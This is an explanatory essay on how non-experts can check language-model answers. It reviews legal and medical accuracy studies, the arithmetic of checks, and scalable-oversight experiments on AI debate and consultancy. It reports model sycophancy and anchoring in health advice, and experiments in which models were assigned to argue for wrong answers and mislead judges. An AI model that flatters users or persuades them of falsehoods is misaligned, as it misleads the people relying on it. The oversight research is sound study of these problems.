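# How non-experts can get trustworthy answers from language models: debate, preregistration and cross-checking

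## Why a non-expert cannot simply judge the answer

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, having learned from a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to ask about medicine, law, tax and other fields in which they have no training. The answers are often right, but when one is wrong, the person asking usually doesn't know enough to tell by reading it. A non-expert is someone who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer on its content alone in the field they are asking about, so a heart surgeon asking about contract law is a non-expert.

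Researchers and users have proposed several remedies. Two models can argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them (debate). A second model can look for faults in the first model's answer. The person can compare the answer with another model, a source or a calculation (cross-checking), write down their own answer before looking, or decide in advance which checks the answer has to pass (preregistration, a practice from experimental science). All of these take more effort than reading the answer and forming an impression of it. Whether they are worth the effort depends on how reliable that impression is, and the evidence so far indicates that it is unreliable.

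*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 15 models on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. Each written answer was scored from 0 to 1 by how well it matched an expert's reference answer. One question was which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator, the neutral third party who helps two sides settle a dispute. The correct answer is Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022, and the average score was 0.09. If a model named Article 12 of the same law and added a sensible sentence about the training a conciliator needs, a Colombian lawyer might doubt the number and look it up. To anyone else, the answer would look just like a correct one.

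### How answers go wrong

The best-known fault of language models is that they invent facts. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had invented. Such inventions may be less common than their fame suggests. When Manrique and colleagues had a grading model classify 5,140 citations of Colombian laws, only 1.6% pointed to a law that did not exist, while 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim. The remaining 53.2% were correct.

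So the commoner fault, at least in that test, is the misread or misattributed source, and it is nastier for a non-expert, since a quick search will confirm that the law exists. The models differed enormously here: 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct against 23.1% for the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. (GPT-5.4 was also the grader, which is awkward. But a legal team that checked a sample by hand agreed with the grader's verdict on wrong or invented citations in 91% of cases, and found it harsher on GPT-5.4's answers than on the others'.)

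An answer can also be out of date. A model learns from text up to some date, and unless it can search the web, it may still state a rule that a legislature has since replaced. Of the ten written questions on which the 15 models did worst, eight concerned a statute or ruling from 2022 or later. The lowest average score, 0.04, was on a question about which magistrate wrote a 2025 ruling. Outdated training text is probably only part of the explanation, because most of those questions also required one exact name or number, and the models also did badly on a question that required an exact name from 2003.

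The remaining fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes or seems to want. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the agreement strengthens the belief and discourages a second look. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a similar effect in the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In some versions, family or friends played the symptoms down. In borderline cases this shifted the tool's advice, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (1 would mean no effect; the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6). The paper's term for this is anchoring, and nobody in the cases was asking the tool to agree with them, so the effect is related to sycophancy but perhaps not the same thing.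 Either way, the error confirms something the user supplied, so the user has little reason to suspect it.

### Why fluency and confidence do not help

Wrong answers may not read noticeably worse than correct ones. Manrique and colleagues came close to testing this when they scored 11,055 written answers for correctness and for how directly they addressed the question. The rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.08, so answers that stayed on topic were hardly more likely to be correct than those that wandered. Across the 15 models the correlation was negative (−0.46), though with so few models that could be chance. Longer answers did tend to score higher on correctness, with a correlation of 0.21 across answers, but this is partly because the scoring gives a long answer more chances to include something correct.

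The Colombian test did not measure how confident the answers sounded, which is a separate matter from whether they were on topic. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on earlier work for the claims that models state fabricated content in the same assured prose as everything else, imitate the outward signs of expertise (citations, structure, a firm tone), and cannot reliably signal when they are unsure. People can often learn something from a human adviser's hesitation, and they seem to look for the same cue in chatbots, where there is much less useful hesitation to notice.

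### How often current models are wrong

Language models have no single error rate, and the published ones vary widely. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in the Colombian benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly 9.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 13.1%, GPT-5.4 14.1% and the weakest model, Command R, 42.3%. This format favours the models because the right answer is among the options. On written answers, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1. That score measures overlap with a reference answer, not the share of answers that were right. The legal team judged 41.8% of a sample of these answers useful to a practising lawyer. None of those tested could search the web, and all three leading makers have since released newer models.

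Models' medical advice is similarly uneven. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) asked 22 ChatGPT models whether the patient in each of 45 cases needed emergency care, ordinary care or none, and ran each case ten times per model. The best model was right 74% of the time, and they found no overall improvement from older models to newer ones. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) to see someone within a day or two.

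Other comparisons do show progress. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), researchers tested 12 models on 211 questions that models had previously answered wrongly and that medical experts had validated. The three GPT-5 versions each answered at least 39% correctly, compared with 15% or less for the older GPT-4o. Because the researchers chose difficult questions, the error rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, but the gap between old and new models is still informative. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison using patients' questions about breathing problems, GPT-5.5 did better than two other models. Many of the answers were accurate, but all three models made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

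A non-expert therefore faces a chance of error that ranges from under 10% to over 50%, depending on the question, and will find it hard to tell where their own question falls in that range.

### What happened when members of the public did the asking

All of those tests give the model a complete and well-formed question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem themselves. The study, led from the University of Oxford, is a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

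Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden terrible headache on a night out, and revised them until they agreed on the best next step, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a next step and naming the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

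Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the next step and worse at identifying conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one.

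Bean and colleagues went through the conversations and found that information had been lost on both sides. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of chats with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, well below what each model managed when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the missing symptoms came up later in only 7 of those 16. A doctor would have asked about them, but a non-expert does not know which symptoms matter.

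The other problem arose when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their lists were barely more accurate than the suggestions. When asked to explain their decisions, two participants seemed to treat the chatbot as a person, saying, for example, that it had seemed "pretty confident". Another participant, much more cleverly, held back a symptom and later used it to test the condition the model proposed.

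In one case, two people described nearly the same symptoms to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room. It told the other, who had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Neither user could have known that the diagnosis depended on the word "suddenly".

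The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may partly reflect the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favors long lists, and the participants wrote short ones. They were also acting out a scenario for a small fee, without the fear that might make a real patient more or less thorough. But neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine, who were scored and paid the same way.

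The trial ran between August and October 2024 and used three models from that year. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether their users would do any better. Higher test scores may not help users, because for some scenarios in the trial a model scored above 80% on matching questions from medical licensing exams while the people using it scored below 20%. Results from simulated patients, played by another model, did not predict the human results well either. The newer studies described above tested models on written cases without lay users, so they do not show whether lay users would do better with newer models.

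Two further trials might provide more evidence. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary internet search in 6,360 participants. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is listed as recruiting. It will test whether a redesigned interface gets users to describe their symptoms fully and interpret the advice correctly.

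### Overreliance and underreliance

Some participants in the Oxford trial accepted wrong suggestions from a model (overreliance), and some rejected right ones (underreliance). Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. A person can distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice because they are tired or in a hurry.

Measuring overreliance and underreliance requires questions with known answers and a record of what the person did with each response. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject. Both rates are needed because two people can make the same number of correct decisions while relying on the model very differently. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. One user accepts everything and makes 80 correct decisions.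 Her overreliance rate is 100% and her underreliance rate is zero. A more sceptical user rejects 10 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. She also makes 80 correct decisions, but her rates are 50% and 12.5%. If a warning label changed the first user's behaviour to match the second's, a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect.

In practice the measurement gets messier. Real answers are often partly right, so "accept" and "reject" do not always fit. And someone who already held the model's view has not relied on it by agreeing, which is why an experimenter may want the person's own answer on record first. (How people respond when the model then contradicts them is a subject of its own.)

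### What a check is worth

A non-expert can easily lower one of the two error rates by accepting every answer or rejecting every answer. Lowering both requires a check that right answers pass more often than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often, by dividing the share of right answers that pass by the share of wrong answers that pass.

Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and 95% of right answers pass some check. To know how far to trust an answer that passes, one also needs to know how many wrong answers pass. The two cases below each use 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

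| Wrong answers that pass | Right answers passing | Wrong answers passing | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 760 | 120 | 760 of 880, about 86% | 40 of 120, about 33% |
| 20% | 760 | 40 | 760 of 800, or 95% | 40 of 200, or 20% |

The same sum goes faster in odds. A chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

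odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

The first check has a ratio of 95/60, or about 1.58, which raises the odds from 4 (80%) to about 6.3 (86%). The second has a ratio of 95/20, or 4.75, which raises them to 19 (95%). The weaker check adds only about 6 percentage points, even though 95% of right answers pass it. A check that right and wrong answers pass equally often has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. Based on the Colombian results, "it addresses my question directly" is close to such a check.

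The same formula can be applied to the figures from earlier in this section. Suppose a user looks up every law that a model cites and accepts the citation if the law exists. On the pooled Colombian figures, all the correct citations pass, but so do about 97% of the faulty ones, because nearly all of those point to real laws. The ratio is about 1.04, so a pass raises the chance that the citation is correct only from 53% to 54%. The participants in the Oxford trial can also be treated as a check on their chatbots' suggestions. Moving from 34.0% correct to 38.7% corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1.2, assuming that the conditions in their final answers came from the chat.

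Combining weak checks helps less than one might hope. Three checks with a ratio of 1.58 would together raise the 80% to about 94%, still slightly short of the single good check, and only if their errors were independent. Often they are not; different models, for instance, tend to make the same mistakes. The most important number in the formula is also one that a non-expert cannot observe: how often wrong answers pass. To them, a wrong answer that passes looks like a right one, so somebody has to measure the rate on questions where the truth is known.

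### Withholding knowledge on purpose

Researchers in scalable oversight study how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate. They also worry about future systems whose work no human expert could check. Nobody can test a supervision method directly on such work, because nobody knows the right answers. The researchers therefore use questions with known answers and give them to a judge, the person or weaker model that must decide whether an answer is right. The judge lacks something that the answering models have, such as the text a question is about or the ability to solve the problem. The researchers then compare how often the judge reaches the right verdict with and without a given method. A judge who lacks only the text is an imperfect stand-in for a non-expert, because that judge can understand a passage as soon as someone quotes it. A person with no legal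 training may have Article 28 open and still not know whether it answers the question.

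## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, introduced the idea of having AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They described it as a game in which two systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. Each system's only goal is to win, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information.

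"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. The first system proposes Alaska and the second Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate narrows to the one point still in dispute, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

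The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system facing an equally capable opponent does best by being honest. They supported the idea with a proof about idealised debaters, but said only experiments could show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

### A demonstration with handwritten digits

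The language models of 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge.

Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% and the honest debater's win rate was 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any mistake, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

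A debater could choose pixels that misled the judge, but it could not fake them. Irving and colleagues thought this constraint was essential, because debating a coin flip is useless if the coin is never revealed. They acknowledged that they wanted debaters that think better than the judge but had none, so they used debaters that know more. The reading experiments that followed also used debaters that know more than the judge, with a story instead of a picture.

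### How a debate about a story works

Those experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and their results are now historical because newer models have replaced every debater and judge model in them. All the experiments used questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts in the debates were science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The dataset's difficult questions are those that most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, but whose answers readers with unlimited time agreed on.

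The details vary from one experiment to another, but a typical debate goes like this:

1. The researchers take a question, its correct answer, and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.
2. They assign one answer to each debater. The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question and the two answers.
3. Each debater writes a short argument containing quotations. A program compares the quotations with the story and marks the ones that match word for word. The judge has instructions to trust only these verified quotations.
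4. The debaters read each other's arguments and reply, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the judge has heard enough.
5. The judge chooses an answer, often with a probability attached.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers while the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right only half the time.

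*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes this sample question: "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" The ship is run by a talking machine and is carrying off a group of humans against their will. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters.

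The debater defending the correct answer quotes the machine begging a passenger not to hurt himself, because "My masters will be displeased". The debater defending the wrong answer quotes the same line and argues that an employer who wants captives undamaged is probably a bounty hunter. Both quote the line accurately, and the second argument is not absurd to someone who hasn't read the story.

In the replies, the debater attacking the correct answer quotes a line about being caught "like rabbits in a snare" as a sign of the masters' ill intent. The debater attacking the bounty-hunter answer quotes the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". This nearly settles the question, and a judge can see why without knowing anything else about the story. The same debater also claims that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Quotations can't prove this, though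 one that mentioned bounty hunters would disprove it.

### Short debates did not help

People wrote those arguments because models could not yet do it well enough. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had started with a simpler experiment, without replies, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. In it, 14 freelance writers produced the arguments and 194 online workers acted as judges. The workers could look at the story for only 90 seconds. Some had the story alone, some also had quotations the writers had picked out, and some had the quotations and the arguments.

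With the story alone, accuracy was between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Quotations raised it to between 72.3% and 74.0%. With both quotations and arguments, it was between 67.7% and 71.7%, so the arguments didn't help and may have slightly reduced accuracy. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through.

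The second experiment added the replies, gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had both rounds of argument. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Longer debates between people

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. This time the judge could not see the story at all, but could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies.

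The judges also stated how sure they were, and they lost the most points when they were confident and wrong. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who ended on 90% for the right answer would score about −0.15, and one who ended on 90% for the wrong answer would score about −3.3. Someone who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges in debates did slightly better than that, averaging −0.89, while judges in consultancies did worse, averaging −1.24. When judges in debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

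Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at misleading judges as a consultant. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases.

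### Debates between models

Within months, model debaters did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a model that couldn't see the story pick the most persuasive one. The debates ran for three rounds. To keep the amount of material equal, each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300. The judges were models and the 21 people who remained after training and selection, none of whom had read the stories.

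| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap. Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript. However, human judges could be more reliable if they declined to decide when unsure. Excluding verdicts held with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

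Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, by changing the underlying model and the number of drafts it could choose from. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did. In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models, having been trained towards honesty, began as weak advocates of wrong answers and so had more room to improve at arguing for them. In consultancy there was no opponent to offset that improvement.

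A debate can also serve as a check on an answer. If judges are right 84% of the time, the right answer wins 84% of debates and the wrong one wins 16%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.25. For the human consultancies the ratio is about 2.2, since judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers and, if the assignments split evenly, about 88% of the right ones. If an answer starts with an 80% chance of being right, winning a debate would raise that chance to about 95%, while a judge's acceptance in a consultancy would raise it to about 90%. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that the same rates would hold outside the experiment.

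### What happened when the judge could see everything

The judges in all these experiments could not read the text being debated. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but is less capable than the debaters. They used nine sets of questions. Three involved an article that only the debaters could read. The other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, gave the judge the same information as the debaters. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models, ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, with no human participants.

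Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that debate "always led to more accuracy", which is correct for that comparison. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. Comparing debate with a judge who answers the question alone is a more demanding test.

On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than when answering alone. Debate mostly lost this advantage on tasks where nothing was hidden. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better answering alone. The image questions also showed no significant difference. Judges still tended to be more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but the effect was smaller than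 Khan and colleagues had found, and it was weakest where nothing was hidden.

Kenton and colleagues partly defend debate by suggesting that model judges may lack practice at judging, since developers train models to answer questions and hardly ever to judge arguments. That could be right, but their experiment can't confirm it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, except that nobody has told the chatbot to argue for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues also studied this case, using only the consultancies in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement had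 a likelihood ratio close to 1. When an opponent argued back, judges became somewhat less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones.

### Were the arguments doing any work?

Most of these results could be explained by the debaters, who had the text, showing the judge the relevant sentences. Khan and colleagues tested this by comparing debates in which the debaters could only quote the text, only argue, or do both. A model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy, apparently because they gave the debater with the wrong answer more ways to persuade the judge. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with human judges, who benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments.

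The DeepMind results suggest the same. Debate helped when the debaters could pass on information from a text the judge could not read, but even the weakest judges did better when they could read the article themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also concludes from the earlier experiments that some of debate's success came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

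The amount of evidence alone does not predict how well judges do. In the New York experiment, consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters did together, and revealed 5.8% of the story on average against 3.5% in debates, but their judges did worse. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies (about 13 cases), the judge had failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had good reason to supply that passage. Debate therefore helps mainly by adding evidence that the other side would prefer to leave out.

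An opponent can also help without quoting anything. Michael and colleagues suggest that when a well-informed opponent doesn't dispute a claim, the judge can rely on it without seeing proof. For example, a judge can accept an unchallenged statement that the story never mentions bounty hunters, because the opponent would surely have quoted any mention of them. But silence is informative only because the opponent could have produced a verified quotation. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

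This also helps explain the early failures. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to longer debates, letting judges ask questions, and preventing judges from reading the story. The questions now seem unimportant, since Khan and colleagues found no benefit from them. Extra rounds did little for model judges but may matter more to people, since a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in the New York debates came from judges who had stopped after one round. Hiding the story is the most convincing explanation. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the text themselves, and those who saw no arguments were already given the best quotations, so a debate could add little.

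### When a real user is in the judge's position

Someone who asks a chatbot about a long report, lease or insurance policy they won't read is in nearly the same position as these judges. They could ask two models to argue for opposing readings and support each point with an exact quotation, then search the document for every quotation. This search replaces the experimenters' verification program, and it is worth doing by hand because Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. If the relevant part is short enough to read, reading it is better than any debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023), one of the New York researchers, concedes that a long enough debate would end up quoting the entire story to the judge.

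The experiments differ from real use in two ways. They always offered two answers, one of which was right, whereas a user may be choosing between two wrong ones. Also, a clause in an insurance policy, unlike a line from a science-fiction story, may depend on a definition forty pages earlier or on a court ruling that isn't in the document.

Irving asked in Quanta Magazine, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" It is not always access to a text. Someone checking a calculation or a logical argument may have everything on the screen and still be unable to judge it, and debate did little for Kenton and colleagues' judges in that situation. Questions that need deep expertise are harder still. Bowman describes a set of questions written by chemists, physicists and biologists on which experts from other sciences did poorly, even though they could find and read sources on the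 web for half an hour or more. In the Oxford medical trial, the participants knew the symptoms and the chatbot did not, so no quotation from a hidden text would have supplied the word "suddenly".

### What has changed since 2024

Judges can benefit from a second model even when no text is hidden. Elasky and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. They replaced the second debater with a critic that was free to agree with the first model's answer. The judge did better than in consultancy in three of five pairings of models and no better in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. However, a program could verify the answers in both tasks,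 which is seldom true of a non-expert's questions.

Later work has also cast doubt on assigning debaters the answers they defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when defending what they already believe. That helps the judge if the belief is correct and hurts if it isn't. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker also had a significant advantage, which Kenton and colleagues had looked for and not found.

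In 91% of debates, the judges in the New York experiment began with almost no opinion, putting the chance of either answer at between 45% and 55%. But people with a question about their health or legal rights often have a view already. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges stated their beliefs before the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

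## Debates judged by laypeople who start with a belief

People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). If that tendency is strong enough, a debate will just give each reader more support for the view they started with. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested for this effect in 507 people recruited through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research.

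### A debate about supersonic aircraft

The researchers chose ten real scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as quantum computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each one, they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific statements that fit with them.

For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that humans have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound. The false one is that nobody has managed to do so reliably. The participant picks one, then chooses between two specific statements about American policy in the 1970s and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. According to the true one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. According to the false one, the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the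 idea proved unviable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will lean towards the second, because there would have been nothing to ban. (The general belief matched the specific choice about 67% of the time.)

The participant then reads a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words. One debater cites Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976, and the American ban of 1973. The other argues that the research programmes had failed and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Afterwards the participant chooses again.

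Anyone who remembers Concorde will find this an uneven contest, partly because the researchers required the debater with the false statement to argue from the false general belief. It could not admit that Concorde flew and quibble about the policy. A dishonest debater that was free to choose its argument might be harder to catch. The true statement is also doubtful, because by the honest debater's dates the ban came three years before Concorde's first commercial flight, and it's hard to see which existing market it held back. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but had no outside experts check them.

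Unlike the debates about stories, these had no verified quotations. Participants were also told not to look anything up, so they could judge only by what they already knew and which argument was more coherent.

### How many people changed their minds

In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the right specific statement before reading, and 53 (57.6%) did so afterwards. Nineteen people moved from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Those who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the others went from 61.7% to 70.2%.

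This is a real correction, but it leaves 39 of the 92 people wrong. Those who began with the false belief still did worse than chance, and their average confidence had risen from 61 to 70. The starting accuracy of 41.3% was also below chance, which left plenty of room for improvement. With 92 people, the 95% interval around the final 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 67%, so these judges may not have ended up better than guessing.

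Two of the other experiments began with the same steps before a group discussion. After reading a debate, 127 people in one experiment went from 52.0% to 63.0% accuracy, and 105 people in the other went from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was statistically significant alone. Across all three experiments, accuracy among 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. A gain of about 10 percentage points is probably a better estimate than the headline figure of 16.

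Winning one of these debates is weak evidence that an answer is right. If the right side wins 58.6% of debates, a win has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 5.25 for the human debates about stories. A win would raise an 80% chance of being right to about 85%.

Judgments were somewhat more accurate when people felt confident in them. Carro and colleagues pooled participants from the debate and discussion experiments and found that accuracy rose from 61.3% across all judgments to 74.0% for those rated 75 or above on the confidence scale. It was 75.0% for those rated 85 or above, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. Khan and colleagues' judges were 94% accurate on the questions they felt sure about, which made up 65% of the total.

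Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They scored 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the final score was almost the same as in the main experiment. But the interval for the difference between the two final scores runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is also consistent with no carry-over.

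### Debate compared with a single adviser

Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen of them switched from a wrong answer to the right one, while 18 switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Yet their confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than debate produced.

Accuracy rose significantly in the debate group but not in the consultancy group, which doesn't establish that debate worked better than consultancy. One group's result can be significant and the other's not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance, so the difference itself has to be tested. Carro and colleagues report no such test between debate and consultancy for human judges.

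A rough calculation from their published figures puts final accuracy about 9 points higher after debate, with a 95% interval from −6 to +24. Comparing how much each group's accuracy changed gives debate a larger advantage of 19 points (2 to 36), but this shrinks to 13 points (−3 to 28) if all 324 debate readers are included. Debate probably did better, but these data aren't enough to be sure.

An earlier experiment provides better evidence on this comparison. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people to find 34 who held mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. These 68 judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite,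 and judges could question it over three rounds. The experiment produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
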